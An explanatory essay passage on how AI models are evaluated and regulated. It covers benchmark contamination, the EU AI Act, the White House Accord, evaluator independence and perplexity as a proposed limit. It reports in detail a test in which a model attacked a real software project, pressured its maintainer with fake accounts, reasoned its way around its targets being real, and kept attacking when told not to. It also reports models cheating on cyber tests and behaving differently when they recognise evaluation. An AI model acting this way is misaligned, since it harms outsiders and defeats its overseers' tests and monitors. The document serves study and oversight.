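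Others have adopted the approach, including UK AISI, which reports that the length of tasks models can complete in its narrow set of cyber tests has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. It has also shown that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes both the agent's measured ability and how fast the most capable models appear to improve. A doubling time therefore means little unless that limit is also reported. Task length is probably the best available guide to the direction and rough speed of progress on well-specified software tasks, but it is too imprecise for decisions that depend on whether a model's horizon is 10 hours or 20.

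### Contamination, saturation and retirement

A benchmark can lose its meaning after people start using it. The most familiar cause is contamination, where the test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues checked for it by writing roughly 1,200 new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, which three institutes later used in their first joint test. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models' scores hardly changed, so contamination had inflated some scores but did not explain the general progress.

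A score can also rise because a model reaches the answer in a way the test's designers didn't intend. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber abilities. Evaluators can detect this by reading the logs, but not from an average score.

SWE-bench Verified was both contaminated and saturated by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's staff examined 138 of the 500 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. If the faulty tests made about 82 problems impossible to solve honestly, a perfect programmer would have scored about 84%, and a model could have scored much higher only by remembering the answers.

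This suggests that evaluators should stop using a benchmark to compare leading models once the models' scores differ by no more than the errors in the answer key or the likely effect of contamination. The benchmark can still be useful for testing small models, or for noticing that an update has broken something. The American crash-test institute similarly updated or dropped tests that nearly every new car passed.

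When a benchmark is retired, scores on its replacement can't be compared with the old ones. Diabetes researchers faced this problem when they replaced their blood assay, so they kept running some samples on both the old and new assays. METR did something similar by testing older models on its new tasks. When companies switch benchmarks without such overlap, outsiders can't tell whether progress has slowed.

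### Models that recognise tests

Language models can learn what tests look like from their training data, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

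Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Developers have found some direct evidence that it does. When they altered models' internal activity or written reasoning so that the models treated the situation as real, some misbehaved more often. The size of the effect varies a good deal between models and tests.

Good results therefore became harder to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage AI safety research and confirmed no cases. In an April 2026 update on newer models, UK AISI said it couldn't rule out that models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated, and more runs of the same test wouldn't settle that.

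### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately left internet access on and turned off some of the safety filters, and its security staff later noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

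In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. This is a supply-chain attack, which aims to reach victims through software they trust. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model's written reasoning had described the people it targeted as simulated characters in the exercise.

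In most tests of this kind such a statement would be true, so testers can't tell whether the model would have held back if the person had been real. Here it was false, and the researchers could examine how the model had arrived at it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary the model had been working from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer and the internet were real. They then let the model continue, with another program simulating the responses to its actions so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model whether attacking would be harmful or out of scope.

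After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it went on attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Anthropic's own replay had similar results. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns from one point, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

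The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. It cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning, though they say they had only indirect evidence of its cause.

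For test writers, the most important result may be the gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions. The model would have scored well on a questionnaire about whether attacking a stranger's software is acceptable. The problem is familiar in psychology from Campbell and Fiske's tables, in which two methods of measuring the same trait barely agreed.

The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was.

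| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
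| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros probably mean different things. Opus 5.5's stated reasons were mostly about scope or harm, while GPT-5.5's were mostly that it couldn't make the attack work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might therefore have gone further.

Models' awareness of the test can bias such figures in either direction. A model that thinks its targets are fake may attack more than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may instead attack less. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models raised it much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether those models were better behaved or just better at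 spotting the test.

Anthropic had similar trouble with four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests because of a misconfigured internet connection. In July, when it knew of only three, it attributed them largely to the models' belief that everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Its pre-release tests had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. They had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

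Anthropic then built one, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, far above the 1% and 0.3% in the British scenarios. The two tests counted different actions, and Anthropic's left the model no legitimate way to succeed. Mythos 5 did worse than its successors on both, but neither percentage can be used to estimate how often these models would attack someone in ordinary use. ImageNet had the same limitation on a much easier problem, since it ranked systems well but didn't predict their accuracy on new photographs.

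### The case for testing anyway

People who run evaluations can argue that the alternatives to testing are often worse. The developers in METR's first trial had used AI on their own work for weeks and still misjudged whether it sped them up or slowed them down. Without a controlled measurement, people would have had to rely on the developers' confident impressions. Records of real use avoid artificial questions, but they exist only after a company has released the model, and somebody has to recognise the failures in them. Anthropic had to scan about 481 million transcripts for further incidents like its own.

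The reply is strongest when a test finds bad behaviour. The British institute learned what Mythos 5 would do by running a test, even if the test was less contained than it should have been. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated. Finding no bad behaviour is much weaker evidence, particularly if the model often recognises tests.

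Prandi and colleagues recommend that regulators combine benchmarks with attacks by experts and monitoring of models in use. Combining methods helps only if they fail in different ways. Anthropic tested its monitors on the earlier incidents. One that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led it to classify the situation as one where nothing real was at stake. The monitors designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour.

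## AI evaluations in law and industry commitments, 2024 to December 2026

Lawmakers have begun to require tests of AI models while researchers are still arguing about what the results mean. The European Union requires testing by law. In the United States, most of the pressure to test comes from a few states and from promises companies have made to the White House. These rules and promises mainly cover who must test and what they must report, and give much less detail on which test to run or what result is good enough.

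### The European Union's AI Act

Most of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. One chapter covers general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. If such a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the company providing it must evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

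Nobody had standardised protocols for most of the dangers that worried legislators. European law has an established way to fill such gaps. The European Commission asks the EU's standards bodies to write a harmonised standard, then cites the finished document in the EU's official journal. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it hasn't. American employers had a similar protection if they validated a hiring test as the Uniform Guidelines described.

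Until there is a harmonised standard, companies can rely on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that follows neither has to persuade the Commission that its own approach is adequate. The signatories promise that their evaluations will have three qualities:

1. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself, without errors in the method.
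2. External validity means that the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
3. Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results when they use the same data, code and conditions.

A virtual computer that crashes during a hacking task threatens internal validity, and a model that behaves better because it recognises the test threatens external validity. Reproducibility, as the code defines it, is easier to achieve than matching results from different steel-testing laboratories. If the American institute had run Singapore's faulty software in the governments' first joint test, both teams would probably have got the same wrong mathematics score.

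The code sets no numerical threshold for any of these qualities, whereas the American car safety agency rejects a crash-test dummy whose results vary by more than 10%. Prandi and colleagues found that well-known benchmarks don't cover the code's list of risks, so companies also have to create many of the tests themselves.

The harmonised standards are late. The standards bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025, and that October they opened a first draft, on quality management, to public comment. In November the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, in some cases until August 2028, because companies had no standards to follow. The Commission's original request for standards covered these uses but not general-purpose models, whose makers have had duties under the law since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026. The makers of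 the most capable models therefore had to use standardised protocols before any harmonised standard specified which ones.

### American laws and the White House Accord

The most detailed federal rules on testing AI apply to the government's own systems. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes White House budget office memos that require agencies to test important AI systems in realistic conditions before using them. Agencies must also write an impact assessment, have an independent reviewer within the agency check it, and monitor the system once it is in use. In 2025, the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories with a single "high-impact" category, but kept most of this procedure.

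Agencies must also make sure their contracts let them test what they buy. Private buyers have no such rule. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly bought a licence forbidding any "test or review" of the product, even though the school had its own experts on AI governance. The clause was removed in last-minute negotiations.

The main American laws on companies that build AI models come from the states. California passed a law in 2025 that covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of these developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and must summarise the results and the role of any outside evaluators when they release a model. The law doesn't set a result that a model must achieve. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. In the same month, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force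 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy (Payne, 2025, *White House Executive Order*).

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). One concerns standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ AI evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit.

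An earlier Californian bill, SB-813, would have given companies more reason to cooperate. It would have protected a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its systems if the company followed the rules of a licensed private regulator (The Dispatch, *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*). In 2025, a committee held the bill back. This protection is more generous than a presumption of conformity, and would be hard to justify while nobody knows how well the private regulators' tests predict harm.

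Congress has not passed a general AI testing law, although a bill called the Frontier Act would require tests. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticised one proposal for federal rules because its central requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, relied on methods and certified assessors "that do not yet exist". The government tests some models before release through CAISI, a centre at NIST, but companies take part voluntarily. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI, which describes itself as industry's main point of contact in government, is not an independent evaluator.

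On 29 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into real systems during tests, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) The Accord has no legal force, but Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attended the signing, though he had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

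The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers of control the companies accepted. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator will check it independently, and a committee of the board will receive the reports.

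CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that the companies and the White House agreed on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims for a board committee to have met to review its compliance.

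The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the companies have to settle the minimum standards for the controls. The companies write those standards themselves, and the auditors check whether the controls are "operating as intended", which seems to mean as the company intended. An auditor could truthfully report that a monitoring system works as designed even if the design misses the most dangerous behaviour. Steel laboratories catch such faults in their testing machines by breaking bars of known toughness. An auditor could similarly plant known misbehaviour and count how often the monitors catch it, but the Accord doesn't require this.

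### Time, access and money

The Accord doesn't specify how long outside evaluators get or what they may see. Several evaluation organisations have tried to set a minimum through AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which they work. It includes questions about access, time and conflicts of interest, and evaluators publish their answers.

One such disclosure came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit five days, then received only four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

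Short deadlines mainly make reassuring results less reliable. Evaluators need time to try different prompts and tools, so finding no problems in four days is weaker evidence of safety than finding no problems in 20. A company that wants a reassuring report therefore has little reason to offer more time.

*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, an advocacy group that promotes independent verification, points out that evaluators often can't see how a model reached an answer, so their whole method depends on the access they get. In the British institute's simulated attacks, for example, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, and only their written reasoning suggested that they had stopped short for different reasons.

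Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in California's legislature, told reporters that evaluators had said they must be careful because they wanted companies to "let us back in". METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, according to NPR. It also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies.

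Anthropic announced a different arrangement in September 2026, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. This should help with both time and access. However, Accenture already had a deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and neither company addressed the potential conflict of interest in its press release.

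A strict ban on such ties would leave few qualified evaluators, because the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear power and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will usually have crossed paths in their careers. Disclosure is therefore a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

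Changing who pays the evaluators might do more. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the present system to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators through a common fund, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, as Jefferson Public Radio reports. Older fields offer some support for changing who pays. Insurers, who lose money when cars protect people badly, pay for the American crash-test institute, and government buyers helped pay for NIST's tests of face recognition. Even with a common fund, somebody other than the companies would need to choose the evaluators, or companies could shop around as before.

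More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking companies to accept evaluators who keep full editorial control over their reports. They also want several groups to test each model, with the same access as the company's own safety staff. If one group softened its report to keep its access, another might publish the problem. The companies have been more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments may help to confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise "in appropriate contexts". Without a legal requirement, the companies decide which contexts are appropriate.

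California's registry could become a first step towards accreditation, but a registry alone shows only that an organisation exists. Laboratories that test blood or steel have to get the right answer on samples with known values. An accreditor could give AI evaluators a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see whether they find it within the usual time. This would show how often an evaluator misses a danger. Courts heard bite-mark experts for decades without a comparable error rate.

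### Perplexity as a limit on AI ability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity to set limits on AI models. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM introduced the measure in 1977 to describe how hard a speech recognition task was. Researchers have since used it mostly to track how well a language model predicts text.

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For *n* tokens,

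perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a text begins "The kettle" and continues "is boiling over". A model gives "is" a probability of 1/2, then "boiling" 1/4, then "over" 1/8. The product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words. If further training raises the probability of "over" to 1/2, the perplexity falls to about 2.5. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

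Developers usually report the natural logarithm of the perplexity, which they call the loss, so a perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for solving problems and behaving as the developer wants.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss on 22 November. He proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). He warned that AI might help bring major advances in training as soon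 as 2027, faster than researchers could improve their monitoring. He did not specify the milestone or who would verify that a company had reached it.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued that society should limit how far AI may exceed human ability. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they called perplexity the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ and thought that perplexity combined with other evaluations was the most promising basis for the limits.

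The advantages of perplexity are that it is a single number developers already calculate, it doesn't saturate as exam-style benchmarks do, and nobody has to write or grade questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for tracking progress and quotes a METR staff member who thinks it is a much better measure than training compute, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute.

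Laws in Europe and California now rely on the amount of computing used to train a model. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Unless California counts operations differently, those models fall below the threshold in its 2025 law, although they are more capable than the models available when legislators chose it.

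In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replies to Pachocki with objections to perplexity. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The clearest drawback is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

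| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss while their capability index rose from 130 to 140. Pretraining loss is therefore a poor measure of what a finished model can do, or, in psychologists' terms, it has poor construct validity.

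Kaplan also invoked Goodhart's law and argued that developers could easily manipulate the number. A company facing a perplexity cap would want its model to look worse, the reverse of the usual incentive, and it is easy to make a model predict one kind of text badly. If the test used computer code, for example, a developer could leave similar code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later by reinforcement learning. Volkswagen's emissions cheating was harder in one respect, because its cars had to run cleanly during the test.

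The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. If its rewards are flawed, a model can learn to earn high rewards without doing what its developers want. IT之家 reports that in Anthropic's automated tests, scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that this trend is harder to interpret because models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

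According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is difficult to compare between laboratories. Comparison is difficult partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. If one model split "is boiling over" into three tokens and another split it into six, and both gave the whole phrase a probability of 1/64, their perplexities would be 4 and 2, although they predicted the phrase equally well. Developers can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but the result still depends on the text. OpenAI measured perplexity on its private code, so outsiders can't check its figures or run another company's model on the same material.

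A perplexity limit would therefore set a number without fully specifying the instrument for measuring it, the same defect that the 1972 ruling found in the crash-test rule. An independent body could fix part of this by choosing a secret text and running every company's pretrained model on it, as NIST does with photographs for face recognition. Different laboratories could then agree on the measure, but Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning would remain.

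Kaplan's alternatives include capability benchmarks on finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and auditors who work inside the companies. Kaplan also suggests waiting before using a new model to build its successor. These alternatives address more of the danger than perplexity does, but they bring back the problems that made a simple number attractive, namely elicitation, saturation and models recognizing tests. The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki had proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements.

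### Who should decide what counts as a good test

OpenAI has presented perplexity as a way to keep the companies' promise in the Accord to establish standards together, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, the information researchers Abdu and Jacobs (2026) object to companies using the word "standard" so freely. People accept standards partly because they are made under rules for representing different interests and dealing with opposing views. Most AI evaluations have had no such process. A company or research group releases one, and a company that dislikes its result can choose from many others.

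Abdu and Jacobs argue that calling these evaluations standards gives them, and the companies that create them, unearned authority. OpenAI, for instance, has cited its own evaluations as evidence of leadership on child safety, bias and elections. Anyone who builds a test about elections must decide which harms count and whose interests matter, and skill in machine learning doesn't qualify them to make those decisions for the public.

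Abdu and Jacobs also criticise the comparison with older industries. In testimony to the US Senate in 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the science of testing AI was far less mature than the testing of aircraft and cars, and asked for more funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs interpret this as a reason to delay regulation and put the industry's experts at the centre of it. The testimony can also be taken at face value, since the science was immature and did need money, although a company benefits from delay whether or not it intends to cause it.

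They are less convincing when they write that other fields use evaluations to check compliance with standards already agreed, whereas in AI the evaluations come first. Tests have come before standards in other fields too. Engineers were breaking notched bars for decades before ASTM published a standard for the test, and the blood assay in the diabetes trial became a reference only after the trial had shown its value. Consensus hasn't guaranteed good tests either. The crash dummy that the court rejected came from a recognised engineering society, and bite-mark examiners had a professional board.

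Abdu and Jacobs accept that industry has often dominated standards bodies, and they don't expect more formal standards to solve the problems of AI evaluation. They want policymakers to decide first what an evaluation is for, with the people affected represented in that decision. This is the strongest part of their argument, because even a perfectly reproducible test can't determine how much risk the public should accept. In a report on a related question, NIST sketches how to find out whether an AI standard achieves its aims, such as reducing harm or increasing public trust.

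Ho and colleagues argue that statutes on government performance, evidence-based policy and procurement already give American agencies the power, and often the duty, to find out whether their programmes work. An agency that uses AI to process benefit claims could try the system in a few offices, randomly assign some claims to it, and keep checking samples of its decisions. Benchmarks use fixed questions, so they can't show how claimants and staff will use the system or whether it will get worse as the claims change.

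The medical trial led by Bean supports this approach, because the researchers had to study real users to discover that the models' high scores didn't carry over to the people using them. Elected legislators also wrote the laws that Ho and colleagues rely on, which partly answers Abdu and Jacobs's complaint about legitimacy. But evaluation during use works best for harms that are fairly common and reversible. An agency can correct a wrongly refused benefit, but nobody can run a trial to see whether a model helps someone start an epidemic. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that evaluators need independence and money, and that federal mandates may not last.

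Other people want binding rules now, even though the measurements are immature. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He thinks only a law that requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be can change this. The history of ship fractures supports acting early, because more ships would have broken if the American authorities had waited for reliable impact-testing machines before they changed how they built ships.

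The main objection is that early rules can entrench bad practice. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only to satisfy the law. A weak but legally required test may also reassure people more than no test at all. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, worries that companies will run tests mainly for show without strong legal requirements.

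These objections are strong against a pass mark on a benchmark, because a company could train for it and nobody knows which score is safe. They are weaker against rules on how evaluations happen, such as the right to publish findings or a minimum period of access. A regulator could enforce AEF-1's 20 business days mostly by checking dates. Before it could enforce a limit on perplexity, it would need an agreed text to measure it on and someone outside the companies to run the test.
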